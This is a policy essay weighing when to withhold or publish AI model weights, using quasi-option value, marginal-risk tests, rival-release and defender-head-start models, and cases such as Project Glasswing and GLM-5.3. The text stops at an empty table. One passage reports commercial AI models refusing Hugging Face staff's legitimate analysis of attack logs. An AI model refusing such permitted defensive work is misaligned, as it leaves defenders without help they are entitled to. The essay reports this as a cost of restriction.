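An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A dislike of risk is not among them, so even someone who cares only about the average result should count quasi-option value.

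### A release over two periods

A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The example covers two periods of perhaps six months each. The model brings a benefit of 10 in each period that people have it. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 40 in each of those periods. At the end of the first period, the developer learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, whether or not it has published the weights.

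The numbers are invented, and the example depends on several other assumptions. The developer counts benefits and harms to everybody, not just its own profits, and measures them in the same unit. A benefit in period two is worth as much as one in period one, and nothing after period two matters. The only downside of waiting is that people miss the benefits in the meantime. For now, nobody else can release a similar model.

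If the developer publishes now, the average result is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 in each period, or 4 in total. If it waits, it gets nothing in period one and publishes in period two only if the model is safe, for an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it could recall a release, it would publish at once, gain an average of 2 in period one, and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, for an average total of 2 + 8 = 10.

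| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Publish now, with recall possible | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Waiting is worth 8 if the developer has the information by period two, compared with 4 for publishing now. An ordinary expected-value calculation wrongly favors publishing now, by 4 to 2, because it compares the first row with the last, which assumes the developer would still be guessing in period two. The quasi-option value is 6, the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it.

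*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes this value as a tax that corrects the ordinary calculation. If the developer subtracts the 6 that publishing now destroys, the value of publishing falls from 4 to −2, which is 4 less than the value of waiting. Comparing 8 for waiting with 4 for publishing gives the same margin. The 8 already allows for the later decision, so a developer who uses it should not count the 6 again.

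They were replying to an economist who had confused the quasi-option value, 6 in this example, with the net advantage of waiting, which is 4. Only the net advantage can be negative. If the chance of danger is 10% instead of 20%, publishing now is worth 12 and waiting only 9. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 3, but it is smaller than the benefits lost by waiting, so the developer should publish even though it can never take the model back. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point about wilderness.

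By the ordinary calculation, a developer should publish whenever the chance of danger is below 25%. The correct calculation also accounts for what the developer is about to learn, and by that calculation the developer should publish now only if the chance is below one in seven, or about 14%. A developer that uses the ordinary calculation will therefore publish too early when the chance is between 14% and 25%.

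### A rival may publish first

Now suppose a rival may release the same capability at the start of period two, with probability *s*. Assume that the rival publishes regardless of what period one has revealed, that its model brings the same benefits and harms, and that a second release adds nothing. Publishing now is still worth 4. If the developer waits and no rival publishes, the result is 8 as before. If a rival publishes, people have the capability whether it is safe or not, and period two is worth only 2. Waiting is worth 8(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, or 8 − 6*s*, so it beats publishing now only if *s* is below two thirds.

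If the rival is certain to publish, the developer gives up an average of 2 in period one by waiting and gains nothing afterwards. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, as the measurements suggest, *s* could be high for a six-month period, at least for abilities that open developers have nearly reached.

But *s* matters only when the model is dangerous, because a rival that publishes a safe model does what the developer would have done anyway. The relevant probability is the chance that a rival publishes after the danger is discovered, which may be lower than the chance that it publishes at all. It also depends on whether the rival hears about the danger, so a developer that waits but keeps its findings to itself may lose much of the benefit of waiting.

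The two-thirds threshold also depends on there being only two periods. With ten periods, and a rival whose only chance to publish comes in period two, publishing now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 9 × (8 − 6*s*). Waiting is then better unless *s* is above about 96%, because it loses only one period of benefit, while a dangerous release does harm in every later period. The ten-period version fits a model that finds flaws in browsers less well than one that helps people make viruses, since browser makers can fix the flaws. It also overstates the value of waiting, since a real rival would have nine chances to publish, not one.

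### When the prospect of learning does not favour waiting

A developer can rarely count on learning by a fixed date whether a model is dangerous. If there is no rival and the developer has a probability *r* of finding out in period one, waiting is worth 2 + 6*r*. The case for waiting then grows stronger as the chance of learning rises, and waiting beats publishing now if *r* is above one third.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the prospect of learning more doesn't always favor a smaller irreversible commitment. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had established that it does for all-or-nothing choices and for choices whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. Epstein looked at more complicated cases, such as a firm that must buy its machines now but can hire workers later, once it knows the price of its product. If workers can easily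 replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If workers and machines are mostly useful together, the firm may buy more machines, so that it can hire many workers if the price turns out to be high.

Researchers disagree about how common such exceptions are. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued that economists had read too much into Epstein's result. Some later papers had claimed that the case for caution holds only under certain mathematical conditions. Narain and her co-authors showed that it can also hold when those conditions fail, and judged the real exceptions to be special cases that probably matter little in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one exception arises when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

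Publishing a file is an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result covers it. But deciding how many organisations should receive the weights is a matter of degree, so a developer can't assume that expecting to learn more later is a reason to share them with fewer.

Sometimes the developer can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development. If only publication could reveal whether the model in the earlier example is dangerous, waiting would be worth 2 and publishing 4. The knowledge would come too late for that model, but it could still improve decisions about later ones.

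Much then depends on how small a step is needed to get the information. An oil company can drill one exploratory well before committing to a whole field. The closest equivalent for a model is hosted access, which the developer can end. If hosted use brings the same benefits and reveals the same dangers as publishing the weights, its value is the 10 in the table, made up of 2 in period one and 8 after an informed decision in period two. Neither condition holds fully, since some users need their own copy and hosted use reveals little about what people would do after altering the weights. Developers can learn part of that by altering the weights themselves before release.

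Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the model's hosted launch. Quasi-option value would justify a longer interval if more testing was likely to change the decision, and a shorter one if not.

### Sunstein's principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the economists' idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should keep the option of preventing it later, even if that means spending money, accepting a delay or adding a safety measure.

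Sunstein's main example is climate change, where keeping options open means cutting emissions early, before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. He calls this "act, then learn" and contrasts it with "wait and learn". For model weights, the precaution is to wait before releasing them, so a cautious developer and one that wants more evidence may do the same thing.

American judges already use similar reasoning when they decide whether to pause a project during a lawsuit because it threatens irreparable environmental damage. Judge Warren reasoned this way about the hydrogen-bomb article, and so did the Fifth Circuit about Cody Wilson's gun files.

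The principle is milder than a ban on irreversible steps. Under it, regulators should give up something to keep an option open, but no more than the option is worth. In the first version of the example, the developer should be willing to give up as much as 6 to be able to decide in period two. Waiting means giving up only 2, so it is worthwhile.

The main difficulty is that every choice permanently rules out some alternatives. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) concedes that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. A man who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, the oil is unavailable in years when people could otherwise have used it. According to the OECD text, the cost of a precaution may also be irreversible, for instance when a company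 buys equipment that has only one use. Taken literally, a rule against irreversible loss would therefore count against both releasing a model and withholding it.

Sunstein separates two meanings of "irreversible". In economics, an irreversible loss matters because it removes flexibility that people may want when they know more. In environmental ethics, it matters because nothing else is like the thing lost, as when a species dies out. He argues that it is a mistake to treat such things as interchangeable with other goods, but does not claim that they are infinitely valuable. The two-period example captures the first meaning well but obscures the second, because it measures lives, profits and political freedom in the same unit.

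### What withholding can lose for good

Withholding a model can also cause irreversible losses, the simplest being the benefits people miss while they wait. For example, a patient who dies before a useful medical tool is released cannot benefit from it later.

The size of these losses depends on what people would have done with the weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) find the largest benefit in new applications, since many more people can adapt a model to their own needs. They expect less benefit for safety research, partly because outside researchers often lack the computers to run the largest models. They expect the least benefit for frontier capability, which depends on money, data and staff that few organisations have. A delay therefore mainly holds back practical uses, most of which people can begin later.

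Concentrated power is harder to undo. If a few companies keep the most capable models to themselves, they decide who may use them and on what terms. They can spend the profits on more computing power, and their customers may come to depend on them. They may also gain enough political influence to shape their own regulation. If they later offer to publish their weights, it may be too late for competitors to catch up.

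In the example, if waiting has a 10% chance of causing a lasting loss of 40 through concentrated power, its average value falls from 8 to 4 and its advantage over publishing disappears. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance or of the 20% chance of danger.

Seger and colleagues nonetheless conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They argue for waiting rather than permanent secrecy, since they expect that some of these models may become safe to publish later, as society becomes more resilient and safety methods improve. They accept that there are very good reasons to spread influence over AI more widely, but doubt that publishing weights does this well, because frontier development would stay in a few rich laboratories. A company that publishes a model may even gain influence, as it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products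 and hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues suggest more direct remedies, including public deliberation on major decisions, democratically chosen boards inside the laboratories, and regulation.

Those remedies address the problem of power more directly, but they need companies or legislators to cooperate. A single developer can decide to publish a model, and users then have something that no company can later take away. In October 2026 Elizabeth Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Her view is consistent with the 2023 paper, because even the clearest argument for openness can be outweighed for a particular model.

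*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes both kinds of lasting loss in a mathematical comparison of release policies. The standard version counts a one-time loss against open releases, because nobody can recall the copies, and no such loss against controlled access. Commey then varies this assumption, because controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for instance if a government captures the provider or an attacker compromises it. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases when those losses were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% when they were in the highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that a case for controlled access can depend heavily on assuming that it causes no lasting losses.

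The two risks still differ in an important way, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can never withdraw one it has published. A six-month delay by one company is unlikely to entrench its power if others publish comparable models in that time. Years of secrecy by every leading laboratory would be much more dangerous. If rivals are about to publish, waiting prevents little harm and does little to concentrate power. Waiting can prevent the most harm when no rival is close, but that is also when it leaves the most power with whoever holds the model.

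The example also assumes that the developer will publish once it learns the model is safe. A company that earns a lot from hosted access may prefer not to. If the chance that it would then publish is *u*, and there is no rival, waiting is worth 8*u*, which is better than publishing now only if *u* is above one half. Outsiders who doubt a company's intentions therefore have a reason to object to a delay even if they agree with the company about the danger.

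### When waiting pays

The conditions can be put together if the developer does keep its word, and if the chance of learning the truth doesn't depend on what rivals do. Waiting costs an average of 2 in period one. In return it offers a gain of 6, but only if the truth emerges and no rival publishes first. If *K* is the average lasting loss that waiting causes, for instance by concentrating power, waiting pays when:

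6 × *r* × (1 − *s*) > 2 + *K*

If *K* is zero, an 80% chance of learning the truth and a 25% chance that a rival publishes make the left side 3.6, so the developer should wait. If both chances are 50%, the left side is 1.5 and the developer should publish now. A strong case for waiting thus needs a real prospect of learning, a choice that is likely to stay open, and a tolerable loss from delay. Because the first two are multiplied together, waiting gains little if a rival will publish regardless, however good the tests are, or if nobody uses a long lead to investigate.

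Quasi-option value matters when a model looks worth publishing on present evidence. A developer that delays such a model to learn more should be able to say what it expects to find out, by what date, and which results would lead it to publish. If a release looks harmful on average from the start, the developer should hold the model back even if it expects to learn nothing. This is the case at a 30% chance of danger, where publishing now is worth −4.

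## Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it cannot get something equally useful elsewhere. NTIA therefore wanted to judge releases by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

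Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, such as phishing or voice cloning. Six were incomplete, so none of those was enough to show that open models had increased the harm, though their conclusions could still be right.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake nude pictures, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, but they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. By October 2026 an open model was turning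 published Firefox fixes into working exploits, although only in a test.

They say their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### Small steps that add up

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical problems in laboratory biology, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard "a moving target". Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss,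 the next developer could use it as the baseline for its own model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the danger as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one that nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly risk of some disaster by 10%, which reviewers consider acceptable. After twelve releases the risk is more than three times as high, though reviewers accepted each increase. If they had compared each model with the starting point, they would have seen the risk double by the eighth release.

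With hosted models, companies can reverse some of this by withdrawing the worst ones, but every open release permanently raises the baseline against which people judge the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that developers should never justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, argues in *marginal risk is bs* that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by dividing the same progress into smaller, more frequent releases.

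The test can also excuse every developer at once. In an example adapted from a reply to Krueger's post, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of publishing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it falls to 96% if one of them abstains. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, even though the chance would be zero if all three abstained.

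Companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Williams and her colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

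Still, a developer that compares its model only with the technology of 2023 may withhold something that everyone can already download, which protects nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed standards could also handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers of open-weight models have to prepare early, because nobody can lower the total risk later by withdrawing models.

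The argument from substitutes also requires the substitute to be as good for the relevant users. For the argument to hold in cases of misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions: people with bad intentions must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that the first two always hold and think the third is unlikely. A teenager or a small hospital may have no substitute for a model that a foreign intelligence agency can easily replace.

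### Three groups and their waiting times

Commey's single-author preprint uses this difference between groups to compare release policies mathematically. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic misusers have few such routes, and they become more numerous as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect their own systems and maintain software that others use.

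If a developer restricts its model, adversaries and defenders must each find a substitute good enough for the task. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate λ, however long it has already waited. At a rate of 0.95 a year, the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. The rates of separate routes add, so a group with a rate of 0.5 through rivals' releases and 0.45 through theft has a total rate of 0.95.

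To compare the groups, Commey calculates how much use each gets from the capability over time, counting later use for less. The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, so access in a year's time counts for about 70% as much as access today. A group that gets a substitute at time *T* and keeps it for good has discounted access of

∫ e^(−ρ*t*) d*t*, from *T* to infinity, = e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ.

Because *T* is uncertain, the next step is to average over the possible waiting times. With a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρ*T*) is λ/(λ + ρ). Expected discounted access under restriction is therefore

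*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A group that had the model from the first day would get 1/ρ, or 2.86.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Discounted access under restriction | Share of the access from immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 73% |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 67% |
| People with no other route | 0 | no end | 0 | 0% |

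Adversaries have more access than defenders under restriction whenever their rate is higher. But restriction delays adversaries too, reducing their access from 2.86 to 2.09. Whether that justifies the greater delay to defenders depends on how much harm adversaries would do with the model and how much defenders would prevent.

Which group gains more from publication also depends on when the gain is measured. At time *t*, a group that has to find a substitute still lacks one with probability e^(−λ*t*), so publishing the model adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to its expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey sets *q* at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, publication adds more to adversaries' capability for about the first seven months and more to defenders' after that. If a model is much more useful for attack than for defence, adversaries may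 gain more for far longer.

All these rates are illustrative assumptions. Actual waits may be shorter, since open models have been measured at four to eight months behind closed ones. If a comparable open model appeared after six months on average, everyone able to run it would have a rate of at least 2 a year and keep at least 85% of the access. But Commey warns against treating the lag as a measure of waiting time, because people may also need hardware, money and skill before they can use the new model.

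### When release overtakes control

Commey scores a policy by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and a separate one-time loss. This loss is the expected harm from being unable to recall the copies, beyond the ordinary misuse already counted. In the standard version, it is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions and zero for controlled access.

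The faster adversaries can find a substitute, the less harm control prevents. In a simplified version of the model, let *h* be the yearly harm that adversaries do once they have the capability. Let *g* be the advantage of release over control if adversaries had no other route, which will be negative if release is then the worse choice. The advantage of release is

*g* + (*h*/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises from zero towards one as adversaries get faster, so the second term can never exceed *h*/ρ. Release overtakes control at the rate

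λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρ*g*/*h*,

provided that θ lies between zero and one. The table uses invented values of *g*, with *h* set at 1 and ρ at 0.35.

| Advantage of release if adversaries have no other route (*g*) | Rate at which release overtakes control | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19 a year | 5.3 years |
| −2 | 0.82 a year | 1.2 years |
| −2.5 | 2.45 a year | 5 months |
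| −3 | none | none |

In the last row, control is better no matter how quickly adversaries find a substitute. Even if they found one instantly, the case for release would improve by only 2.86, less than the 3 required. This can happen when opportunists would do a lot of harm or when the loss from irreversibility is large. There is also no threshold when the benefits of release are large enough to make *g* positive, because release is then better even if adversaries could never get the capability any other way.

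A fairly small change in the irreversible loss can change the threshold a lot. Raising that loss by 0.5 lowers *g* by the same amount, for example from −2 to −2.5. Release is then better only if adversaries would find a substitute within five months on average, rather than about 15. People who agree about how fast rivals are moving can therefore still disagree about release.

### Four policies compared

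The full version of the model has four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the AI model on its servers or restricts who may use it. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the AI model before the public does. This gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

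Commey compares the policies first with one set of standard values, then with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, spread across chosen ranges.

| Policy | Score with the standard values | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
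| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, immediately | −1.955 | 6.8% |

All four scores are negative because the harms outweigh the benefits, so only the differences between them matter. The defender-first window beats immediate release with safeguards by 0.045, compared with a typical margin of 0.227 between the best policy and the runner-up across the 2,048 combinations. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allows, and Commey says not to treat this length as a recommendation.

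Open weights with safeguards are the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, but that is not the probability that they are the right policy, because nobody knows how likely the various combinations are. The shares also change with the ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widens them, almost the same as safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

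Some assumptions matter in ways these tests don't show. The discount rate stays at 0.35 throughout, so harm ten years from now counts for only about 3% as much as harm today. A model that helps people make viruses could be dangerous for much longer than ten years, and almost all of the later harm would have to be counted in the one-time loss, which is itself a guess.

Commey also assumes that defenders under controlled access must find a substitute before the capability helps them. This assumption fits a model that a company shares with only a few partners better than it fits a public service like ChatGPT, where most defenders can open an account on the first day. Those defenders would be delayed only if the service refused their requests or they couldn't send it their data.

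Hugging Face ran into both problems after the break-in of July 2026. Its staff wanted to use AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, the commercial models they tried first refused, because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards treated them as attacks. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. This is one case, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how long it takes to get an exception.

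### Whom restriction stops

Restricting access hinders opportunistic users most and well-funded states least. In the standard version of Commey's analysis, controlled access prevents 96% of the opportunistic misuse that would follow a release with minimal restrictions, but it only delays adversaries' access, by about a year on average. Both figures are assumptions, but it seems right that opportunistic users are hindered more. A state can pay for spies, engineers and chips, while a person who wants to harass a classmate will mostly use whatever is free and easy to find.

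Opportunistic misuse also affects the choice of policy more than the speed of adversaries does. Controlled access is the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it is in the highest. It is best in 25.3% of the combinations where adversaries are in the slowest quarter, and in 12.9% where they are in the fastest.

If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another one doesn't reduce what that state can do, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. With Commey's standard values, publishing with safeguards would add 0.21 a year in opportunistic misuse and 0.13 a year for the irreversible loss, against 0.26 in general benefits. The benefits of publishing would outweigh the harms if it also helped defenders prevent harm worth more than about 0.08 a year. "They already have it" is therefore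 a good answer to worries about that state, but not to worries about opportunists, who account for the larger of the two harms.

Hardware may keep many opportunists away from the largest models even after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of frontier open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, co-developed the framework and has an interest in the question. The argument has some force, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. But an opportunist doesn't have to own the chips if another company runs the model and sells access, and smaller models tend to catch up with the largest ones within a year or so.

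Default safeguards may also be less useful than Commey assumes. In the standard version, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on to many others. An opportunist then only needs to find a copy. The safeguards would still stop opportunists who don't look for one, but their share may shrink as altered versions become better known.

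Withholding a model delays opportunists only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. Commey assumes that controlled access keeps their misuse at the same low level indefinitely, but a rival's open release would give opportunists, defenders and adversaries access on the same day. Only differences in hardware and skill would then affect how soon each group could use the model. If such a release is likely within six months, a single developer that withholds its model can expect about six months of reduced opportunistic misuse.

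A developer that wants to delay states as well has to protect the weights. Suppose theft and distillation contribute 0.25 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95. Stopping both would lower it to 0.70, the defenders' rate, and remove the adversaries' advantage in access. A company that refuses to publish its weights but stores them carelessly may mainly delay people who would never steal them.

Before claiming that restriction gains time, a developer should therefore say whom it expects to delay and by how long. Zhang finds that pre-release tests often leave these assumptions unstated, and proposes describing possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Commey would have reviewers list each group's routes to a substitute and estimate how much release would add to that group's capabilities by a given date. The most useful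 estimate would be how long adversaries and defenders actually take to obtain a substitute, which Commey says nobody has yet measured.

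## Using the time before others catch up

Withholding a model for six months prevents some misuse during those months. It reduces harm afterwards only if defenders use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do.

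Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep AI that could help with catastrophic attacks out of terrorists' hands indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner objects that terrorists need only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid, rather than the best model available, and the cost of reproducing any fixed level falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on access to dangerous AI would likewise grow more invasive and less effective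 over time.

Toner still supports a temporary delay, such as keeping new frontier models private until open ones catch up. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start preparing for a capability before any model has it. But forecasts can be premature. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which ran that summer, found no clear benefit. Starting early still wastes little if the preparations would also help against natural outbreaks.

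Toner does not promise that buffers will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would leave no buffer, because everyone would already have the weights.

### The chance of finishing in time

Defenders have to find a weakness, build a fix and get it to the people who need it, and nobody is safer until that last step is done. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish all three steps in time.

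Suppose a developer gives a model to selected defenders today and plans to release it to everyone after τ years. The defenders put their protection in place at a constant rate μ per year, and adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The defenders get a real head start only if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

The probability density for the defenders finishing at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that adversaries still lack a substitute at that time is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives

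∫ μe^(−μ*t*) e^(−λ*t*) d*t*, from 0 to τ, = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if there were no public release. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

The table uses Commey's rate for adversaries, 0.95 a year, and compares two speeds of defence. The faster, 2.5 a year, is Commey's illustrative value for selected defenders. The slower, 0.3 a year, is an invented value for a defence that takes years.

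| Time until public release | Fast defence (4.8 months on average) | Slow defence (3.3 years on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Five months | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Two years | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| No public release | 0.72 | 0.24 |

With a fast defence, a five-month window gives defenders a slightly better than even chance of success, and extending it beyond a year adds almost nothing. With a slow defence, the chance stays below one in four even if the developer never releases the model, because adversaries will usually have found a substitute first. In Commey's more extreme example, adversaries need only three months on average and defenders need two years. A one-year window then gives defenders an 11% chance of success, and an endless window barely increases it.

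Software is closer to the fast column, although hospitals and factories often go years without updating their equipment. Biological countermeasures are closer to the slow column. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in record time, but the first authorisation still came almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

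Constant rates make the slow defence look better than it is. They imply that an unfinished vaccine has the same chance of being ready within the next month however long developers have worked on it, but developers have to design, test and manufacture it in turn. Suppose instead that each defence consists of three successive steps of equal average length, with the same average total as before. For a five-month window, the chance of success then falls from 55% to 48% for the fast defence, and from 10% to about 0.5% for the slow one.

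A buffer of a few months is therefore nearly useless for developing a new vaccine, but it may be long enough to tighten screening of DNA orders. Several of Toner's suggestions for biology, such as stockpiling protective equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, can be carried out before anyone knows which pathogen to expect.

The formula describes a single deployment. If 1,000 organisations each install their own protection at the faster rate, on average about 550 will have it in time, leaving 450 exposed. A ransomware gang willing to attack any organisation can choose from those 450. Commey also leaves out the possibility that fixes don't work or that selected defenders leak the model, both of which would lower the odds.

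### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They say the company expected many other models to gain this ability. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

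The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations took part. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source projects. The aim was to let participants find and fix flaws in code they controlled before Mythos Preview or a similar model became widely available.

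The model's hacking ability came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, as Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. This made the size of the jump hard to predict. Some improvement was easier to foresee, because models had already been improving rapidly at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI's tests supported Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. They showed a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and a smaller one on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits.

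Mythos' advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests, though Aisle sells a competing product. If other tools find the same flaws, Glasswing gave defenders less of an advantage than it seemed to. A similar model would then also help attackers less in finding flaws, but it would still help them turn flaws into exploits.

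Anthropic says Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number measures only the first of the three steps, not how many flaws the software makers fixed or how many users installed the fixes. Even if makers fixed 95% of 10,000 flaws, 500 would remain. Finding flaws faster can also overwhelm the people who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers for this work.

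The US government has tried to speed up the later steps. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to verify and rank flaws found with AI's help and pass them to people who can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement did not cover how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws. Without records of how quickly flaws are fixed, outsiders can't tell whether privileged access provided a real head start or protected nobody.

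### The arrival of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later, after a delay for safety testing. Defenders therefore had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of these weights, if the two models are similar enough for one to replace the other. Whether they are depends on which tests one looks at.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
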